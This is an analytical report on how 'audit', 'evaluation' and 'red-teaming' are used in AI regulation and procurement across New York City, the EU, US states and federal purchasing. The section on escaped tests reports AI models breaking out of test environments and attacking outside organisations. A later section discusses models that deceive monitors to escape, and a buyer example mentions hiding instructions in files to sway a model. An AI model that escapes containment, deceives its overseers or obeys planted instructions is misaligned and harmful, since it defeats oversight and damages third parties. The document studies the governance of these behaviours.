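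Two interviewees refused to call themselves auditors because they gave clients advice, which they thought an auditor must not do. Others saw no conflict, and one said working closely with clients on their data made the audit better. Some employers had their audits done in-house, arguing that another department of the same company was independent. Accountants have detailed rules for such cases. One interviewee's firm followed an international accounting standard for assurance, though the city didn't require it.

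The interviewees agreed more about their practical difficulties. Vendors often held the data and were reluctant to share it. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, although the rules forbid it. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that give "stellar results". The rules do little to prevent this. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out, they leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

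According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These are recollections from people who sell audits, so they can't establish how common either problem is. But they are consistent with what Wright and colleagues would expect if employers published mostly good results.

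### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office examines how public bodies do their work, published an audit of the city's enforcement. This was an audit in the public-sector sense, in which the Comptroller's staff judged whether a city department had an effective system for enforcing the law, not whether any hiring tool was biased. They interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, reviewed its earlier checks on companies and made test calls to the city's complaints line.

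According to DLA Piper, the department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. They also found that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 cases concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

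Seventeen potential problems don't necessarily mean that 17 companies were at fault, and the department denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its own evidence was weak. The 32 companies came from Cornell and ACLU researchers' lists of companies with published audits, so the department could learn little from the review about employers that had published nothing. The small number of complaints didn't show that violations were rare either, because three quarters of the test calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

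The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, consult the technology office and check that audits are repeated every year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that it may do so but rarely does.

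In 2026 the department gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former director of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as well as a larger budget, more staff and a research division for complex investigations, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council also ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement now looks more likely, but extra staff alone won't settle which employers the law covers.

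### How much of the failure was due to the word

If the city had required an "annual impact-ratio report" instead of a "bias audit", journalists would have been less likely to write that employers had to prove their software unbiased, and Sense could hardly have claimed that such a report ruled out any bias. People would also have argued less about whether those doing the calculations were auditors. Wright and colleagues avoid the law's term and write "disparate impact audit", because the calculation covers only one kind of bias against a few groups.

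Most of the other failures would have remained. The rules on test data would still have allowed useless ratios calculated from random scores. The law would still have covered only race and sex, leaving out older and disabled applicants. Employers would still have decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and complaints would still have gone to the wrong office. Groves and colleagues found that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrow definition of the tools. Civil-society groups had warned that employers would use the words "substantially assist" to escape the law and had asked the city to remove them, but the city kept them.

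The term "bias audit" may still have made these defects harder to notice, since people who hear that a tool has had one may not ask what it included. But that is hard to prove, and the evidence for the other causes is much more direct. The 23 employers that told Wright and colleagues the law didn't apply to them did not need to misunderstand "audit" to reach that conclusion.

One reasonable defence of such a narrow duty is that compliance is easier to check. If a law told employers to "assess their tools for bias", they could choose the test, and a regulator would struggle to show that any choice was unlawful. By contrast, anyone can see whether an impact ratio is on the website, and anyone with the numbers can check the calculation. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software they built to automate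 the required tests, which would be much harder for a vague duty. Their company sells auditing, but several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues also thought a standard metric was important. One said that first attempts like this law are usually bad but have to come before better ones.

Illinois and Connecticut have chosen different duties for employers. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut will require notices to applicants and employees from October 2027, but no bias audits. The Illinois approach addresses discrimination directly, but someone still has to find evidence of it. New York's ratios could supply some of that evidence if employers published them.

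The defence works for the calculation but not for deciding who has to do it. An inspector can check in seconds that 0.4 divided by 0.5 is 0.8, but can't tell from a website whether a recruiter gave a program's score more weight than an interview. Wright and colleagues propose that such laws cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could then tell whether an employer needs an audit from what the software produces, without working out how recruiters made their decisions.

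## How laws on advanced AI models use the three words

New York City prescribed exactly what its auditors had to calculate, but lawmakers who regulate the most advanced AI models mostly name an activity, such as "model evaluation" or an "independent audit". They leave much of its content to the developer, the auditor or a later code. The table compares the main US and EU texts.

| Legal text | Operative words | By whom? | Against what criteria? | In force in December 2026? |
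|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | "AI red-teaming" | Usually a dedicated red team | None stated | No, revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "conformity assessment" | Usually the provider itself | The Act's requirements | No, postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "model evaluation", "adversarial testing" | The developer | State-of-the-art methods, but no pass mark | Yes |
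| EU AI Act, Article 92 | "evaluations" | The European Commission or its experts | The developer's legal duties, or risk to the EU | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | "independent audits" | A firm the platform pays | The platform's duties under the Act | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" | Whomever the developer chooses, if anyone | The developer's own framework | California yes, New York from January 2027 |
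| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | "independent audit of compliance" | A third party the developer pays | The Act's duties, including following the developer's own framework | Audits start in 2028 |

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It said this testing was "often" done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer, and "most often" by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods, but it required none of this. A developer could probably meet the definition with its own staff and no particular attacker in mind. The order's examples of flaws included discriminatory outputs and risks of misuse, so testing whether a system gives offensive replies and testing whether it helps with hacking would both count.

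The definition was important because the order also required companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to give the government the results of red-team tests based on guidance that NIST was to write. Until the guidance existed, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or with finding software vulnerabilities, so a company that had run no such tests would have had no results to report.

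The order didn't specify how many attacks a team should try, what access it needed or what results should cause concern. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared would probably fit the definition, although some used experts for months and others used members of the public for less than an hour, so the definition seems to have covered very different kinds of work. This doesn't show that the definition led officials to misread a company's report, and they had little experience of such reports before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

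### Conformity assessment and evaluation in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, takes its vocabulary from two groups. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, it uses the language of certification bodies. The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Technical standards are meant to supply much of the detail of these requirements.

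For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It checks its quality-management system and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body. An employer who hears that a hiring tool "has undergone a conformity assessment under EU law" might therefore wrongly assume that an outside inspector checked it. This risk is only an inference from the wording so far, because the EU has postponed the duties for hiring tools and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

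For general-purpose models, the Act uses these words more as machine-learning researchers do. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. The developer must "perform model evaluation" using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", so adversarial testing is part of evaluation. An annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, which can be internal, external or both. The purpose is to identify and reduce systemic risks, but Article 55 doesn't set a score at which a developer must hold a model back.

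The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds detail to the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code's examples of model evaluation include benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps human users.

Signatories also agree to have "independent external evaluators", as well as their own staff, test their models. To qualify, these evaluators must know the relevant area of risk, have experience of evaluating models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. There is no condition about who pays them. Signatories must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

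A developer is exempt from using external evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. It is also exempt if it started looking for them early and found nobody qualified. So a customer who knows only that a developer follows the code can't tell whether any outsider tested a particular model.

In Article 92, by contrast, "evaluations" are investigations by a regulator. The Commission, the EU's executive, may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether its developer is obeying the Act if the documents it has obtained are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A certification body or an accountant might well call the compliance check an audit. The phrase "was evaluated under the AI Act" in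 a press release could therefore refer to the developer's own tests or to an official investigation of the developer.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

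### Whether an escaped test is still "testing"

The first dispute about these powers depends partly on what counts as testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape in this way.

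Both companies gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

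On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incidents. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), finds the same limit in the Act's definitions. The definition of a "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. If OpenAI was testing a model it had never supplied to anyone, it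 may not have been that model's provider, so the duties to evaluate the model, secure it and report incidents may not have applied.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. This matters in practice because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Two passages of the Act give this view some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. Under the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. This implies that they may apply to some other internal uses.

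Article 2's exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act's requirements. This definition describes a planned trial. OpenAI meant its models to stay inside the test environment, so their accidental escape fits the definition badly, even though it harmed a real company, Hugging Face.

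The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission would have to show that the developer should have assessed the risk of an escape better, but not that the test itself was unlawful. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risk applied to the models involved, which should be easier for a model that customers could already use than for one used only inside the company.

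In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) takes a position between the two sides, arguing that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident.

Exempting research makes sense because scientists need to build and study prototypes before they know whether they will ever sell anything, and making them comply with product rules at that stage would be wasteful. They must still obey other laws, including those against hacking, though such laws usually require intent. But under Article 55, developers are supposed to test for dangerous abilities, and these tests are most informative before release. If everything before release is exempt, the Act requires the results of these tests without regulating how safely developers carry them out.

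This ambiguity has already led lawyers to disagree about whether the EU's main AI law applied when models broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission hasn't yet taken a formal position, and no court has ruled on the question.

### The Digital Services Act's audits

An earlier EU law, the Digital Services Act, contains a much more detailed duty to commission an audit. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo "independent audits" at their own expense at least once a year. Auditors check whether the company complies with the Act, including its duties to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. This can involve AI, such as the programs that recommend videos, but the audit isn't a test of an AI model as such.

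The drafters borrowed heavily from accounting. The auditor must give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the Commission's detailed rules call for a reasonable level of assurance, the higher of the accountants' two levels. Auditors may not accept fees that depend on the result. They must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so in the 12 months after it. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't.

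The Digital Services Act's audit requirement answers more of the six questions than Article 55 of the AI Act does. It covers who may do the work, what they must produce and what the company has to do next. The criteria are less satisfactory. Platforms must assess their systemic risks "diligently" and adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them. An accountant can check whether a company carried out a risk assessment by the deadline, but the Digital Services Act sets no threshold for deciding whether its measures against, say, election disinformation are "effective".

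Suppose two platforms have identical safeguards but different auditors. One auditor accepts a written policy and evidence that staff follow it, while the other wants evidence that harmful posts became rarer. Under the Act's wording, the platforms could get different audit opinions without either auditor misapplying a clear rule.

### A description in California and New York, an audit in Illinois

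The main US state laws on advanced AI look very similar, but they differ on whether they require an audit of the developer. California's and Illinois's laws both apply to "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They place their heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

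SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and how it approaches using third parties in those assessments. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law does not require outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by stating that no third party was involved.

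The law defines the developer's own assessment only slightly better. It requires the framework to cover the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, but the developer chooses those thresholds and the tests. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An official could therefore punish a developer more easily for lying about a test than for running a poor one.

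California's lawmakers deliberately left an audit requirement out of SB 53. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal of "independent audits starting in 2030" among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The committee also notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have subjected developers' safeguards to third-party auditing before release, according to the same committee, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

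New York's legislature similarly passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but the state removed it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the law's required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, including the line about third-party evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules, so New York's requirements could still become more specific.

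In both states, then, a company could truthfully say that it "meets all legal requirements on third-party evaluation" without having had such an evaluation. This follows from the wording of the statutes and isn't evidence that any company has misled anyone in this way.

Illinois copied most of California's text and added an audit requirement, which California's law lacks. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the audit clause does not explicitly ban auditors who recently sold the developer other services, though auditors must disclose conflicts of interest.

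The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

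The NYU Stern Center calls the Illinois audit relatively modest because it checks whether a developer follows its own framework, rather than what a model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate. If a developer promised to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and the test consisted of ten easy questions, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test each time and conclude that it had kept its promise. The Center also warns that several developers' existing frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit. If a framework said that the developer "may consult outside experts", for instance, the developer could not break that commitment, because it would also be free not to consult them.

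The audit may go slightly further than that, because it covers every requirement in the same section of the Act, including the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check a published claim that a model "poses no significant biological risk", an auditor might have to judge whether the evidence, such as a test of ten easy questions, could support it. Nobody yet knows whether auditors will interpret the duty this broadly.

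In *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the trade association NetChoice objected that the law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" when no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. It added that there are no certified auditors or agreed method either, so companies could be penalized for failing to get an audit that no one can provide. The NYU Stern Center replied that everyone has until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise.

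NetChoice's objection would be very strong against a duty to certify that a model is safe, but it is weaker against an audit of whether a company followed its own written policy, which accountants and safety auditors already know how to do in other industries. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" is still awkward, because in US accounting it names the rules for auditing financial statements, which have little in common with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Someone will have to decide which of those rules apply. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency-management agency could publish non-binding guidance.

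In the California and Illinois laws, the word "evaluation" also helps to determine which incidents a developer must report. One kind of "critical safety incident" is a model's use of deceptive techniques to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is sensible, since testers who try to provoke deception would otherwise have to report every success. But suppose a model taking a test of its hacking skills deceives the people monitoring it so that it can leave the test environment. The exception probably wouldn't apply, because the developer designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception. The developer would have a better argument for not reporting the incident if it described the test more broadly, as one of "autonomous adversarial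 behaviour".

Another category, loss of control of a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not be reportable under either law unless it involved a qualifying kind of deception or much greater harm. This is an interpretation of the definitions, not a finding by either state.

### A federal bill without licensed evaluators

Congress could replace some of these state rules. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. The bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic said this part of the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Under the bill, evaluators of AI models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill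 weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

If evaluators needed a licence, readers of their reports would know that somebody had checked the evaluator's competence and that the evaluator could lose the right to practise. Without licensing, two organisations with very different skills could both sign reports as evaluators under the same federal law. This is a prediction, since the bill is only a draft.

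Illinois doesn't license auditors either. It requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but lets the developer judge this when hiring. NetChoice cited the lack of licensing as an argument against requiring audits at all. A legislature could instead license auditors first and require audits later, but it would need to know what a competent evaluator does, and the laws passed so far differ on that.

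The two approaches could also conflict. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires independent third-party audits that are "substantially equivalent" or stricter. If Congress required only evaluations, Illinois officials would have to decide whether an evaluation is equivalent to an audit, unless Congress had overridden the Illinois law altogether.

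## What buyers learn from certificates, audits and test reports

Most organisations that use AI buy it, and the seller supplies much of the evidence they use to judge it. Suppose a US federal agency that pays disability benefits wants software to read claimants' medical files and flag urgent cases for fast payment. It invites bids for an "independently evaluated" AI system. One bidder, whose product runs on another company's language model, sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report, a two-page summary of a red-team exercise and some benchmark scores. A certification body, an accounting firm and a security firm did the work behind the first three, so the bidder can truthfully say that outsiders have examined it. But the agency most needs to know whether the software will recognise its urgent cases.

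### The management-system certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for management systems that govern the AI an organisation provides, develops or uses. To be certified, a bidder must assess the risks of its AI and its possible effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It must also state which of the standard's listed controls it applies and justify leaving out the others. The certification body returns for regular checks after certification.

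The agency can conclude that the bidder had these procedures and generally followed them when the auditors visited, but not that anyone tested the claims software. The certificate may not cover the team that makes the software, because a company can have just part of its business certified, or be certified only as a user of AI. The agency should read the certificate's scope and ask for the list of controls.

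Certifiers have had their own AI standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since July 2025. It adds requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025), with clauses on conflicts of interest, technical competence and checks after certification, and a mandatory annex on how long an audit should take. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body, explains that the standard sets specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new. Without such criteria, a certifier could send someone who knew how to check a factory's quality records but had never seen anyone test a model.

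A buyer can ask whether an accreditation body, which checks certifiers, has assessed the bidder's certifier against ISO/IEC 42006. The answer affects how far to trust the certifier's audit of the bidder's procedures. ISO also allows a certifier of AI products to use the bidder's management-system certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid checking the same things twice, but the product would still need its own evaluation.

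### The SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a company that handles other organisations' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which always include security and can also include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the company's controls on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the tests and their results. The agency can learn much more from that list than from a one-page certificate.

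A clean Type 2 report would be good evidence that the bidder controls who can open the medical files and removes access when employees leave. But the term "processing integrity" could mislead a buyer of AI. It refers to whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. An accountant might therefore test whether every uploaded file reaches the model and every recommendation reaches the right case, but would not normally check whether a case marked "not urgent" was in fact urgent.

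The accountant may also leave a supplier's controls out of the examination, provided the report makes this clear. If the bidder sends medical files to the company that runs the language model, the agency may need a separate report on that company.

### The red-team summary and the benchmark scores

Suppose that, according to the summary, a security firm attacked version 3 of the product for ten days and found 14 weaknesses, of which the bidder has fixed 12. The agency can conclude that those weaknesses existed and that somebody competent looked for them. It can't tell whether the firm checked the repairs or how serious the other two weaknesses are. It also can't tell whether the testers tried hiding an instruction in a medical file to make the model mark the case as urgent, which is the trick claimants have most reason to try.

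The bidder reports that the underlying language model answered 91 per cent of a public set of medical exam questions correctly, and that the product classified 96 per cent of 1,000 old claims correctly. The second score seems much more relevant, but it could hide many missed urgent cases. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 claims were urgent. Software that never flagged anything would have scored 95 per cent. If the bidder's product flagged 20 of the 50 urgent claims and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 950, it classified 20 + 940 = 960 claims correctly, or 96 per cent, but missed 60 per cent of the urgent cases.

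The documents also cover different things. The certificate covers a company, the SOC 2 report covers its controls in an earlier period, the red-team summary covers version 3, and the exam score is for another company's model. If the agency is buying version 4, it may have four favourable documents but no test of the product it will receive. The agency could fill some of these gaps itself.

| Document | Question it leaves open | How the agency could find out |
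|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Did the bidder apply its procedures to this product? | Ask for the product's own risk and impact assessments |
| SOC 2 report | Does the language model's owner protect the files too? | Ask for that company's report, or forbid the transfer |
| Red-team summary | Can claimants manipulate the recommendation? | Hide instructions in sample files and see what happens |
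| Benchmark scores | How many of this agency's urgent cases will the software miss? | Run it on past cases that the bidder has never seen |

### What "independent evaluation" means in US federal purchasing

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing rules for federal agencies. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also called M-25-22, requires agencies to test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must also let agencies monitor and evaluate a system regularly after they buy it. For any "independent evaluation", the agency must use data it defined itself. The vendor should not have access to this data, which should resemble what the system will process in use.

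"Independent" here means independent of the vendor, so the agency can do the evaluation itself. If it does, ISO/IEC would call this a second-party assessment, since the agency is the customer. Three outside firms helped produce the bidder's documents, but none is an independent evaluation in OMB's sense, because nobody used the agency's data. The agency had asked bidders for an evaluation that, under its own rules, it was supposed to do itself or at least provide data for.

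OMB also lets an agency leave this testing to the vendor when that is "most appropriate". The agency must then monitor the work closely and, if practicable, require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce. The bidder's 96 per cent figure would not meet this condition without the number of urgent cases and the number of errors of each kind.

A companion memo from OMB, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), requires testing before an agency uses "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The claims software could qualify even if an official approves every payment, because a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But small pilot projects can be exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement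 if, for example, it would unacceptably impede critical operations.

An agency without access to the model or its code can query the system and observe the outputs, or give evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. The second option conflicts with M-25-22, under which vendors should not have access to the data. M-25-21 also warns agencies to ensure vendors don't train their systems on the test data. An agency could reduce the conflict by withholding the correct answers and using each set of test cases only once.

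Red teaming has a much smaller place in these rules. M-25-22 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of developing test methods for general use, which the memo doesn't cover. A third memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, gave agencies until March 2026 to start requiring the language models they buy to follow principles on political neutrality and truthfulness. According to Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies may ask vendors about their use of red teaming to guard against biased output, and may ask for bias evaluations and benchmark scores. The bidder's summary would not help answer these requests, because the security firm was looking for ways to break in.

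Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. Vendors may also know little about the model they are selling. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes OMB acknowledging that how much an agency can learn when it buys from a third party depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The bidder for the claims software is such a third party, and may be unable to say how the language model was tested for bias.

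### When the product changes after the sale

A test result can go out of date quickly. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026 after 61 days' notice. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down the same day, so some customers may have had to replace a model and their testing tools at the same time.

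The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has tried to address this with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The government may also run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its employees use it. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a vendor's standard ban on benchmarking should not prevent these tests.

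If a change makes a system materially less truthful or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must tell the government within seven days. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may already have used the worse version for weeks. If another company decides to retire the model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange access to the successor. The agency buying the claims software might therefore get no 30-day window.

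GSA's AI contract clause sets no passing score. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend the model's use at any time. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. This gives agencies a lot of power, but a contractor can't tell in advance what result would be good enough, and two agencies could reach opposite decisions about the same score.

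### The case for certificates, and its limits

The best argument for management-system certificates is that AI products change often. If the bidder replaces its language model every few months, last year's benchmark score was measured on a product that no longer exists, but the bidder's habits may well last longer. A company that routinely tests new versions, records complaints and investigates errors is more likely to notice when version 5 starts missing urgent cases. A buyer can't observe those habits in a demonstration, and few buyers could afford to send their own auditors to every bidder.

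This argument assumes that good procedures lead to good products, which is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Kim and colleagues' assurance method examines both procedures and products, and they tried it on systems including a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They rely on the "widely accepted premise" that process shapes outcomes, and acknowledge that testing it rigorously would take long studies across many fields. They also class ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance intended mainly for organisations to govern themselves, which isn't how a buyer would use it.

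A certified company can follow its procedures and still sell unsuitable software. If the bidder required every product to reach 95 per cent accuracy before release, the claims software would pass, even though it misses most urgent cases. Certificates may also make buyers more confident than they should be. Benbouzid and colleagues write that third-party auditing increases "apparent trust", especially when it ends in a recognised certification.

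The claims software's certificate deserves some weight when the agency compares how bidders would handle future changes, but almost none when it judges whether the software finds urgent cases. Testing the software on a few hundred past claims would take an afternoon and give better evidence of that.

### British guidance and the IEEE standard

The UK government uses "assurance" much more broadly than accountants do. Its 2024 introductory guidance applies the word to any process of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, including a company's own risk assessment. It lists two kinds of audit. A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfairness, and a compliance audit checks whether an organisation follows its policies and the law. A buyer learns more from these names than from "audit" alone, but an "assured" product may not have been examined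 by anyone outside the company. The guidance is advisory, whereas US federal agencies have to follow OMB's memos.

IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE, covers how public bodies buy AI: defining the problem, evaluating the vendor, evaluating the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. Because the vendor and the product are evaluated separately, an official would file the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under the vendor and then notice that there was almost no evidence about the product. OMB's memos give agencies firmer instructions about test data but don't separate the vendor from the product as clearly.

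### Whether buyers have been misled

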